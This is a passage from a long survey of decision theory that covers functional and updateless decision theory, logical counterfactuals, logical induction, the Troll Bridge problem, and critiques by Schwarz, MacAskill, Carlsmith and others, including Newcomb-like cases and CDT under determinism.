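Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred not to rely on a given graph. They describe an operator, true(φ), that would take any logical sentence φ and revise the agent's beliefs to fit a scenario in which φ holds, even if φ is false. The agent could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, and find the consequences of her own output in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares did not know how to define this operator, so their formula takes the graph G as an input. FDT as published is therefore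 a theory of explicit control, like TDT. They call working out the graph from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

An agent cannot avoid reasoning about impossible outputs by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, f, in place of her actual one, d. The replacement itself involves no impossible output, but Newcomb's predictor has modelled d. For the prediction to match her act, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d responds as if d behaved like f, which again means reasoning about an output that d cannot produce.

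Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible, and that people often notice when someone is predicting them. This is a fair reply for an agent who is still deliberating, since she doesn't yet know her own output. It helps less if she has already computed the prediction. People also manage such reasoning tolerably well, but that doesn't show which graph is right when their intuitions conflict.

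### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical induction*, a 2016 theory, set a standard for the probabilities that Dai had left to the mathematical intuition module. It treats each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for each share, at which it will buy or sell, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, the standard requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. A reasoner that persistently undervalued some easily recognised class of true statements would fail this standard.

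An agent with such prices can estimate the value of an act by conditioning on the statement that it performs that act. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem:

1. One trader starts with most of the money. It makes conditional bets, which the market cancels if their condition turns out to be false.
2. It bets that taking $5 would yield 5, and that taking $10 would yield less than that.
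3. The prices follow its bets, so the agent takes the $5.
4. The bets about the $5 were accurate, and the market cancels those about the $10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

This shows only that some logical inductors behave badly, and a reply to the post gave a small change that fixes this example. If the reasoner respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved, it will know that taking $10 yields 10. The difficulty remains when the agent can't prove what its actions yield and must generalise from experience, which is why it needed probabilities in the first place.

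The conditional probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the act has probability zero, the result is undefined. If the act has a probability of 0.001, a joint probability of 0.0009 makes the outcome 90% likely and a joint probability of 0.0001 makes it 10% likely, so a tiny error in the agent's beliefs can reverse its decision. The agent's estimates are least reliable for the acts it is nearly sure it won't perform, but it needs those estimates to justify rejecting those acts.

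A standard remedy is *epsilon exploration*, in which the agent performs each available act with some small probability ε, however bad it expects the act to be. This gives it evidence about every act and solves five-and-ten, except that the agent still occasionally takes the $5 when it explores. In other problems, trying a bad act even once could be disastrous.

Exploration can also hide the dependence that the agent needs to find. In another version of the problem, the agent gets a little more for taking the 10 and much more if a predictor expected it to take the 5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore, and its prediction is the same either way. The agent therefore concludes from experience that taking the 10 always yields slightly more and is unrelated to the prediction, so it settles on the 10 and misses the large reward. It ends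 up two-boxing even though it conditions on its acts, as EDT recommends. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect against an opponent that is trying to imitate it.

The post's other obstacle concerns updatelessness. Suppose the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor doesn't. Taking the 10 is always worth a little more than taking the 5. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 on seeing 0 and the 10 on seeing 1. But an agent that has seen 0 has nothing to gain from the prediction, so it takes the 10. People face similar choices when they refuse to answer harmless questions so that a later refusal won't give anything away. A UDT agent would choose a policy using the beliefs it had before it saw the bit. If the bit is the result of a computation, the agent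 would have to go back to an earlier state of its mathematical beliefs, and a logical inductor has no prior that could serve this purpose.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that is difficult both for agents that reason by proof and for agents that reason by probability. An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or stay put, for a utility of 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the reason counts as bad if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the highest utility, and stays put if it can't prove that either is better.

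Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields something better than −10.
3. Peano arithmetic can then prove that the agent crosses, and that its utility is both −10 and something else. It is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility really is −10.
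5. This shows that if X is provable, X is true. Peano arithmetic can follow the argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Its caution is defensible because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. The problem is closely related to the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length.

That defence fails for an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose that the agent has probabilities and gives probability zero to anything it can refute. It follows a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, performing any act to which it gives probability zero. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected utility, and stays put if they are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thought that this had a probability of q, crossing would be worth

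10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 10 − 20q

so it should cross whenever q is below one half. But consider X again:

1. Suppose that X is provable. The agent then gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and staying put an expected utility of 0.
2. Suppose that it crosses anyway. It can't have done so for the higher expected utility, so it must have followed the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
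4. So if X is provable, X is true, and by Löb's theorem X is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, however small it thinks q is. Reducing the loss from 10 to a millionth would make no difference. A logical inductor that faces the problem repeatedly may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop permanently when it discovers the proof.

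The argument closely parallels the smoking lesion. An agent that smokes probably has the lesion, and an agent that crosses has faulty reasoning. In both cases the agent refrains because the act would be evidence of something bad about the agent. Proof search and conditional probability lead to the same mistake because both add "I do this" to the agent's beliefs as if it were an observation.

One can defend the reasoning on the grounds that someone who could cross only by being irrational had better not cross, since irrational people get blown up. But a chess player considering a strange move shouldn't reject it because only a madman would play it and a madman would bungle the rest of the game. She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it is mad. This objection seems stronger, especially since the only thing wrong with crossing is a proof that agents accept as a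 reason not to cross.

Another objection is that the proof depends on arbitrary details, such as how the agent breaks ties. It does, but the troll can change its own rule to match. The chicken rule is harder to drop, because it protects the agent from spurious proofs. An agent could escape the trap if proving X didn't immediately make it certain of X. It could also evaluate crossing with a counterfactual that held its own sanity fixed. Any theory that supplied such counterfactuals would work, including a causal one, but an agent that also wants to cooperate with its copies needs logical counterfactuals.

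### Doing without impossible worlds

A 2020 post, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, argues that no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals is possible, because describing a self-contradictory world in enough detail exposes the contradiction. In its example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and confirms that A returns X. The robot still believes that it could have taken action Y, but then A would have returned Y, which contradicts what the robot confirmed.

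One alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. The robot compares material conditionals before it knows what it will do, as Slepnev's proof-searching agents do, and it has the same problem with spurious proofs. This view also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. An observer with more computing power already knows what the other agent will do, so the conditionals about the rejected options are vacuously true for the observer.

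The post favors *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had taken action Y, its code would have been some other program, B, instead of A. The programmers would have written B, and the robot would have read B when it inspected itself. This account involves no contradiction, and it avoids the problem of spurious proofs because a proof that A returns X doesn't apply to a robot that takes Y, and so runs B. The drawback is that the agent's choice has implications for what it saw earlier and what its programmers did.

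In the discussion, a critic imagined an agent that repeatedly chooses between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine a world whose programmers built an agent that goes right despite all its experience. That world might differ from ours in many ways, and right might pay 100 there. The agent could then go right to resemble its counterpart in that world. The defender answered that imagining a perfect maximiser choosing the worse option is even stranger, but agreed that the case was similar to the smoking lesion and that the approach would have a lot in common with EDT.

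The critic's point seems decisive against using the idea without some limit on how far the imagined world may differ from the real one. Policy-dependent source code also appears to lose part of what made ambient control attractive. In Nesov's world2(), the predictor runs a differently written program that happens to compute the same output. If the agent's code had been B, there is no obvious reason the predictor's program would have changed too.

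### Six theories on one set of graphs

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) return to graphs to compare the main theories. In a *mechanised* graph, every ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that determines how it responds to its parents. The mechanism variable for the agent's decision, D, is her decision rule, written here as R. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to the mechanism variable for the prediction, because the predictor has studied what kind of agent she is.

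An agent can condition on her choice or intervene on it, and she can intervene in a physical graph or a *logical-causal* one. The two graphs differ in the twins' dilemma, where both twins get their policies from the same source code. Intervening on one twin's policy in the physical graph changes only what the code produced in that twin's machine. In the logical-causal graph, the intervention changes what the code produces wherever it runs, so the other twin's policy changes too.

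She can also be *updateful*, choosing D given her observations, or *updateless*, choosing R without conditioning on them. This gives six theories, where U is utility and O is her observations.

| Theory | What it maximises | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins' dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given D, O) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U given do(D), O), physical graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
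| Updateful FDT | E(U given do(D), O), logical-causal graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U given R) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U given do(R)), physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E(U given do(R)), logical-causal graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The verdict in the transparent boxes depends only on whether the theory is updateless, while the verdict in the twins' dilemma depends only on how the theory treats the link between the twins. Updateless CDT agrees with Salamon's agent who sets her physical workings.

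The graphs also show why some versions of the transparent-boxes problem are incoherent. If the predictor has to foresee what the agent will actually do, she can adopt the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing" and make him wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let predictions depend on her decision rule, R, and never on her decision, D. The predictor then foresees how she would respond to a full box, and her rule determines that response whether or not she sees one.

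They also ask how an agent could learn which graph she is in. For EDT, she can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and what they get. For CDT, she needs a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns acts to similar agents in a way no predictor could have foreseen. Updateless CDT needs the same trial with decision rules in place of acts. For FDT they describe no experiment, because nobody can yet say how an agent would find out about logical interventions, "even in principle". A trial wouldn't help, because an experimenter who changes one twin's output has made only a physical intervention. To change the output in every instance of the algorithm, he must already know which systems are instances, which is what the trial was meant to find out.

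MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it gives the same verdicts in the table and needs only observations. They think the two theories differ only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. This is a reasonable practical proposal, but the difficulty is now in choosing the data. Somebody has to decide which agents count as similar, and an agent who knows her own rule can't condition on having a different one.

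### Splitting up the value of an act

UDT1.01, a 2024 version of updateless decision theory, is meant for an agent who may keep learning how her choices affect other situations. She can't simply carry out a plan fixed at the beginning, because her earlier self might have been wrong about those effects. UDT1.01 divides the value of an act into separate terms and evaluates each with the beliefs of a particular past or present self.

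| Term | What it covers | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on what happens next | Her own, now |
| Retrocausal | Effects on what has already happened, for instance through a prediction | Those of the past self who expected to be affected |
| Acausal | Effects on other ways things could have gone | Those of the latest self who did not know which way they would go |
| Correction | Losses that an earlier self expected because her later self would overlook the special power of early commitments | Those of the earlier self |

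In counterfactual mugging, an agent who has seen heads consults her earlier self, who had not yet seen the coin and who could and would have committed her to paying. She picks the latest such self because a later self knows more. She can't consult a counterpart who saw tails, since that counterpart had no power to commit her. In mathematical cases this counterpart may not exist, because there is no fact about what she would have believed if the digits of pi had been different.

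The agent weighs these terms against each other. If the causal effects turn out to be much larger than her earlier self imagined, they can outweigh the promise she would have made. When the other terms are small, she acts mostly on causal effects, as she would under CDT.

The basic model assumes a finite number of steps and a known function that gives the probability of each observation, depending on the agent's whole policy. It also assumes that these probabilities vary linearly with the probabilities of her acts, and that all her past and future selves agree on the function. Dependence is given in this model, as it is in FDT. If her selves can disagree about the function, she needs to defer to earlier selves, and the rule for doing so assumes that an agent normally does at least as well by leaving a decision to her better-informed later self. This assumption fails if an opponent can see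 a commitment she makes now but can't predict what she will decide later, or if she expects her later self to misjudge the consequences.

UDT1.01 reduces what the agent has to learn. If she tracks how every act affects every other situation, the information she needs over n steps grows roughly as the number of acts times the 2n-th power of the number of possible observations. With two acts, two observations and ten steps, that is about two million numbers. If each past self tracks only how later acts affect her own expected utility, the exponent falls to about n, and about two thousand numbers are enough. An agent can then learn that keeping secrets is generally beneficial without working out which people in which situations would have predicted her. However, even the smaller quantity grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the theory's developer had not managed to make a logical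 inductor the source of UDT1.01's beliefs.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of when an agent would preserve its way of deciding over time, a property known as *tiling*. Earlier work had studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Demski and his co-authors sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of UDT. These results bear on whether an agent would want its successors to decide as it does, if it already has a view of what depends on its choices, but they don't provide that view.

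## Is acausal control really control? (2018–2026)

Even if someone produced a theory of logical counterfactuals that let an agent work out what would follow if her decision procedure returned a different output, she might still ask why this should matter to her choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised this question in his referee report on the paper that introduced FDT, which he made public after the journal rejected the paper. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) argues that a disposition can be good to have without being rational to act on. Schwarz also doubts that anyone can define the suppositions FDT relies on.

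### The blackmailer's dollar

Schwarz imagines a man with a secret that would ruin him. A blackmailer who is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting people offers to keep quiet for $1. The man knows he will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't earn him a useful reputation. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this "insane" because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid the threat.

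Whether an FDT agent refuses depends on how accurate the predictor is. Let e be the chance that the blackmailer misjudges someone, and suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. People who would refuse lose $1,000,000e on average, and people who would pay lose $(1 − e). Refusing is therefore the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. This makes the advice less reckless, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's complaint, because the man has already been blackmailed, and an average that includes people who weren't is no help to him.

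Defenders of FDT argue for it on the grounds that its agents end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Among agents already facing the blackmailer, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse lose everything. Over whole lives, agents disposed to refuse do better, because they are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building a successful agent would look at whole lives, but argues that the engineer should build a different kind of agent if somebody punishes FDT agents.

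A reader replied that CDT does better in fewer cases than FDT, and in none if the predictor never errs. Schwarz agreed that FDT does better on average for purely selfish agents. But he preferred to compare theories across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and admitted that he couldn't prove this was the right test.

Neither test seems neutral. They differ in whether an agent's choice gets credit for keeping her out of a bad situation, which is what the two sides were already arguing about. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues more generally that any comparison of decision theories depends on what would happen if an agent chose differently, and that this depends on how one imagines the different choice coming about. For example, if a miracle overrides her programming at the last moment, the predictor won't have foreseen it, and she does better by paying.

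In Schwarz's other example, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So an FDT agent has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and avoids that misery. The same reader objected that the father must then have been miserable for the same reason, and the grandfather too, and that no line of such ancestors could have started. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the link between father and son to be perfect. With an imperfect link, the story seems coherent.

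He also suggests that changing what agents care about can produce cooperative behaviour. In his version of the twins' dilemma, both get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A twin who minds her sister's sentence as much as her own adds the two together. If her sister stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her sister confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent never makes the total worse, so a CDT agent with these feelings can stay silent. Similarly, a man with enough pride will defy a blackmailer.

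This may well explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't tell a selfish twin what to do. Schwarz concedes that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and says that such situations practically never arise. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes many of the same criticisms in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. In the discussion of that post, a LessWrong reader disputes the claim that such situations practically never arise, arguing that people constantly make decisions that depend on their beliefs about how other people decide.

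### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz's technical objections start from how mathematicians reason about false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever B follows from A, even when B is absurd. If FDT's suppositions work this way, then everything would be true if FDT recommended two-boxing, including that the opaque box contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

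The agent's probabilities also become incoherent when she supposes that her decision function has a different output. She presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it doesn't have that output. She is then certain of some statements but not of what follows from them, which ordinary probability theory forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that an existing theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules of preference, could be adapted to FDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

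He wonders why the agent has to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, since such people exist. Bentham's Bulldog explains the problem with this repair using a case in which a gene makes people likely to take both boxes and the predictor looks only at the gene. Someone who learns that she is disposed to take one box should become more confident that she lacks the gene and that the box is full. She would then take one box for the sake of good news about her genes, which is the mistake FDT's supporters attribute to EDT in the smoking lesion problem.

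Supporters of FDT sometimes reply that CDT needs impossible suppositions too, because a deterministic agent could only have done one thing. Schwarz rejects this. When a causal decision theorist supposes that she takes one box, she imagines a world in which her decision function also outputs "one box", so she doesn't have to imagine acting against her own decision.

A defender of FDT suggested a way to avoid impossible worlds in the case of near-copies. The agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one, and the twin runs a translation of the agent's program. The agent assumes that FDT cooperates in her situation and considers the record of that computation. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives another valid record, so FDT also cooperates in the mirror-image situation. Translating a program doesn't change what it does, so if she cooperates, her twin does too. The same argument works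 for defecting.

This is ambient control by proof. It doesn't fully answer Schwarz, because the proof's conclusion is still a material conditional, which doesn't rule out spurious proofs.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

The best-known example in the debate comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and an agent who takes Left will slowly burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

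CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left. If her algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would have done the same, there would have been no bomb, and she would have saved $100. Let D be the amount of money that is as bad to lose as burning to death:

Policy of taking Left: average loss of D ÷ 10²⁴

Policy of taking Right: loss of $100

Left is the better policy if D is less than $10²⁶. An FDT agent would take Right if she thought no sum of money could make up for such a death. But the problem for FDT remains, since one could replace the $100 with something she would run a tiny risk of death to avoid.

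MacAskill thinks the case violates a principle any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should take the act with the highest payoff.

One reader compared Bomb to a $100 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of winning a million dollars. Not buying the ticket is sensible even if, unknown to you, it would have won. But the agent in Bomb can see what is in the box.

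Another reply is that the agent can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she is, choosing Left saves the real person $100 and hurts nobody. This reply works only if the agent cares about the real person. A selfish agent should take Right, because if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she chooses, and if she is real, Left will kill her.

Readers also complained that the case is underspecified, because it doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a note. If the agent could see no note, a note predicting Left, or a note predicting Right, it has eight policies to compare instead of two. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* removes both this gap and the simulation. In this version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has forecast what the agent would do if it saw a bomb in Left. The Right box now holds a glitter bomb that would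 take hours to clean up. An FDT agent who would accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death to avoid the cleaning still takes Left.

Defenders of FDT can insist that the dependence is part of the problem's definition. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* starts from the assumption that agent and predictor depend on the same decision procedure, and argues that one-boxing must then be correct. That is a reasonable defence in the ordinary Newcomb problem. In Bomb, both sides can accept the assumption and still disagree, because the agent also knows that the prediction is wrong if she chooses Left.

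### Which algorithm is the predictor running?

MacAskill also argues that FDT usually doesn't recommend one-boxing. A predictor who only needs to beat chance could rely on a tendency for Scots to take one box and the English to take both. Such a predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so an FDT agent treats the correlation like the one between smoking and cancer and takes both boxes. Abram Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of their motivation for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

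The supporters have the better answer here. The same issue had already come up for TDT with a predictor who looked at coloured dots on people's foreheads, where two-boxing seemed right. A theory meant to distinguish copies from lesions has to take into account how the predictor works.

It is hard to say where mere correlation ends and prediction begins. If a physical process causes both a tendency to one-box and a full box, an FDT agent takes both boxes. But the process might instead fill the box through a person who examines the process, works out that the agent will take one box, and puts the money in. The FDT agent then presumably takes one box. MacAskill imagines a series of such intermediaries who understand less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice.

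Uncertainty would make this less abrupt. Let q be the agent's probability that the contents of the opaque box depend on her output. With the usual amounts, one-boxing raises the expected contents of that box by $1,000,000q and gives up $1,000, so she takes one box whenever q is above 0.001. The theory's advice still changes at that threshold, as it does in any theory that compares expected values, but the value of one-boxing changes gradually with q. However, MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether the contents depend on her output, and without one there is nothing for q to be the probability of.

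MacAskill's example is a pair of calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country, which shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes a sum and then reverses its sign. If the foreigners use "−" to mark positive numbers, both calculators do the same calculation and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its display. On most accounts of physical computation, a single process also runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy had the same structure as the agent's decision procedure, supposing that the procedure gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

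This is a serious problem for the claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instances of a function vary together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines. It matters less if the agent can reason from the relation between the two outputs. Someone who knows both sign conventions can work out either calculator's answer from the other's display, whether or not they count as running one algorithm. Similarly, a predictor's machine can write "two" where the agent's writes "one" without affecting whether there is money in the box. The agent in Nesov's world2() needed only a theorem relating two outputs.

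That answer assumes somebody has already described the machines as programs. For physical systems, a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post points to the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. Roughly, a system implements a computation if its parts have states that lead to one another as the computation requires, and would do so even from states the system never enters. This rules out many accidental matches, and the commenter thinks that on this account the two calculators run one algorithm with different labels.

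Even a full theory of logical counterfactuals wouldn't specify how similar two decision procedures must be for their outputs to be linked. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (Schmied, 2026) argues that without such a standard, an agent using the theory would reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

Bentham's Bulldog turns the difficulty into a paradox about someone who is psychologically identical to me until we play a prisoner's dilemma, in which he defects. If our algorithms differ, I should defect. But if I defect, we have behaved identically throughout, so perhaps we share an algorithm and I should cooperate. If I cooperate, though, our algorithms differ. An agent that searches for proofs avoids this paradox because it acts on whatever link it can prove before it chooses, and it can't use a match that its choice has yet to create. But proof search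 doesn't answer Bentham's Bulldog's question, which is what I have most reason to do given all the facts.

### Two ideas under attack

These objections apply to different claims, which can be separated using the theories that MacDermott and colleagues compared. An updateful FDT agent cooperates with her twin, but pays the blackmailer and takes Right in Bomb. An updateless CDT agent takes Left if her decision rule physically influenced the predictor, so this choice doesn't require logical dependence. Anyone who finds Bomb decisive should therefore reject updatelessness, but can still cooperate with a copy.

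| Objection | What it bears on | Explicit control | Ambient control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and Bomb | Updatelessness | A problem only if the agent sets aside what she has seen | The same |
| Procreation | Updatelessness and logical dependence together | A problem if the graph links father and son | A problem if the agent can infer the link |
| Undefined suppositions | Logical dependence | The graph supplies answers, but nobody has justified the graph | The agent has to find the answers and has no agreed method |
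| No fact about algorithms | Logical dependence | A problem for whoever draws the graph of a physical system | A problem for physical systems, but not for programs given as text |

In Procreation, the man has the child only if he both treats his father's choice as depending on his own and disregards the fact that he himself exists.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

Acausal control is easiest to defend when the agent doesn't have to ignore anything she has seen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith based his 2021 defence on a version of the twins' prisoner's dilemma. In it, a selfish, deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it far away get exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

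Carlsmith asks you to imagine that you are one of these systems and want certain words to appear on the other's whiteboard. You only have to write them on yours, because your copy will write the same words. Even if somebody offered you ten million dollars to make the boards differ, you would fail. He concludes that you control what the copy writes, in the sense that matters for deciding what to do, although no signal passes between you.

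The same holds across time. Suppose the copying took place on Monday and you choose on Friday. If you keep an untouched copy of your Monday state and run it after you choose, it will make the same choice. Your choice doesn't change the past, as with Drescher's raised hand. In a deterministic world, you can't turn the future from one thing into another either, but people still control it well enough for practical purposes. Carlsmith sees no reason to treat the past differently when it depends on the choice in the same way.

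Like Yudkowsky, he thinks CDT calculates with the wrong numbers. If an agent is 99% sure that her copy will take the $1,000, then under CDT she values sending the million at $10,000 (1% of $1,000,000) and taking the $1,000 at $11,000. But if she sends the million, she should expect to receive a million herself.

Perfect copies make the point vivid, but Carlsmith doesn't think the argument needs them. Small copying errors, different-colored hats, or a little randomness might stop you from choosing the exact words on the other board. But you and your copy would probably still press the same button, and he thinks you should take the correlation between your choices into account as long as it is strong.

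This handles ordinary cases better than a demand for identical algorithms, but it relies on correlation, which also links the smoker to the lesion. So the whiteboard example gives a strong reason not to ignore the copy, but doesn't by itself show how the copy differs from the lesion. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to EDT than many philosophers are, and thinks some supposed counterexamples to it fail. He is confident that CDT is wrong, but not about what should replace it.

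Nate Soares, one of the developers of FDT, agreed with much of this but objected to the use of "you". Carlsmith had described a whole person who feels the wind on his face. Soares argued that a predictor's model doesn't contain that whole person, though it might contain the part of him that settles a simple choice. Soares doesn't think that he, as a whole person, controls the past. He thinks his decision procedure controls the future of every place where it runs, including the predictor's model. On his view, the opaque box is full because the algorithm takes one box, and the person standing in front of the box is a different instance of that algorithm from the one in the predictor's model.

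On this account, no influence runs backwards in time, because each instance affects only what comes after it. The account also explains why a red hat shouldn't matter, as long as the hat plays no part in the decision. But it requires the agent to think of herself as the algorithm, and DiGiovanni argues in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* that this is a substantive claim about what a person is, not just a more general perspective. Good results wouldn't support that claim either, because, as another critic pointed out, the same reasoning would let someone identify with their genes and count whatever helps those genes as success.

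One could also keep the verdict and drop the word "control". *Decisions are not about changing the world* analyzes the twins' dilemma by listing the possible worlds. There are only two, one where both twins cooperate and one where both defect, and the agent finds out which one she lives in by choosing. This avoids any puzzle about distant influence, but a smoker can list possible worlds in the same way.

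### Betting on the past

Carlsmith's Friday choice belongs to a debate among academic philosophers about whether CDT can handle determinism. Arif Ahmed (2014) posed the problem as a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

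Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and the agent can't causally affect the past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if determinism is true, then P is false if she takes Bet 1, and she loses $1, while P is true if she takes Bet 2, and she wins $1. The case involves no copy or predictor. An agent that works from definitions, like Nesov's, would find the dependence immediately, because P is defined by what the agent does.

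Adam Elga's *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022) turns this into a dilemma. Suppose an agent cares only about telling the truth and is confident that a deterministic theory of physics is correct. If someone asks her whether it is, she should surely answer "yes". A causal decision theorist also wants to say that an agent should take an act that causally dominates its rival, like Bet 1. Elga argues that no theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it can require both the "yes" answer and the dominant act.

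1. If supposing an act could make the laws of physics false, then an agent who expects to answer "yes" could suppose that she says "no" and find that "no" would be true. She would have no reason to prefer "yes". So the laws must stay fixed.
2. If the laws are deterministic and stay fixed, a different act requires a different past.
3. Supposing Bet 1 therefore makes P false, and supposing Bet 2 makes P true. Bet 2 comes out ahead.
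4. To recommend Bet 1, the theory has to hold the past fixed, which means letting the laws vary after all.

Fusco defends CDT by treating the laws as a kind of predictor. She relies on *decision dependence*, which means that the values CDT gives to acts can change as the agent becomes surer what she will do. For instance, an agent who starts to expect to take Bet 1 should also become surer that P is false. Fusco uses this to work around an assumption in Elga's proof about the suppositions a causal decision theorist has to make in the two problems.

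If her answer works, it clears CDT of inconsistency, but it doesn't make a bet that is certain to lose a dollar any more attractive. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow takes a similar line about agents who know in advance how their choices will turn out. He argues that some of the supposed problems are really problems for our theories of supposition, and that others are old problems in a new form. He also warns that we can control how confident we are in something without controlling the thing itself. A causal decision theorist would say this about Bet 2, since taking it makes the agent certain of P without giving her any power over the past.

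Both sides need to explain how a determined agent can have options. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that decision theory, as its users intend it, makes sense only if agents choose freely between alternatives. If he is right, a causal decision theorist can't reject control over the past just because the past is already settled, since under determinism the act is already settled too.

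### Probabilities that follow desires

On Herrmann's criterion, an agent takes herself to control something if her probabilities for it track her desires. In the twin case, whether an agent meets this criterion depends on how she reasons. An agent who reasons like Carlsmith wants her copy to cooperate, sees that it will do what she does, and decides to cooperate, which makes her more confident that the copy will cooperate. She would become less confident of this if the payoffs changed so that she wanted both to defect. By Herrmann's criterion, she therefore takes herself to control the copy's choice. A CDT agent also wants her copy to cooperate, since she gets a million dollars if it does, but she expects to defect and so expects the copy to defect. Because she expects the opposite of what she wants, she doesn't take herself to control the copy's choice.

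Each agent is right about herself, so they can't use the criterion to decide how to reason. The criterion also doesn't distinguish a copy from a lesion for an agent who gives up smoking to get good news. She wants to be free of the lesion, and deciding to refrain makes her more confident that she is. Gallow warns about this difference between controlling one's confidence in a fact and controlling the fact itself.

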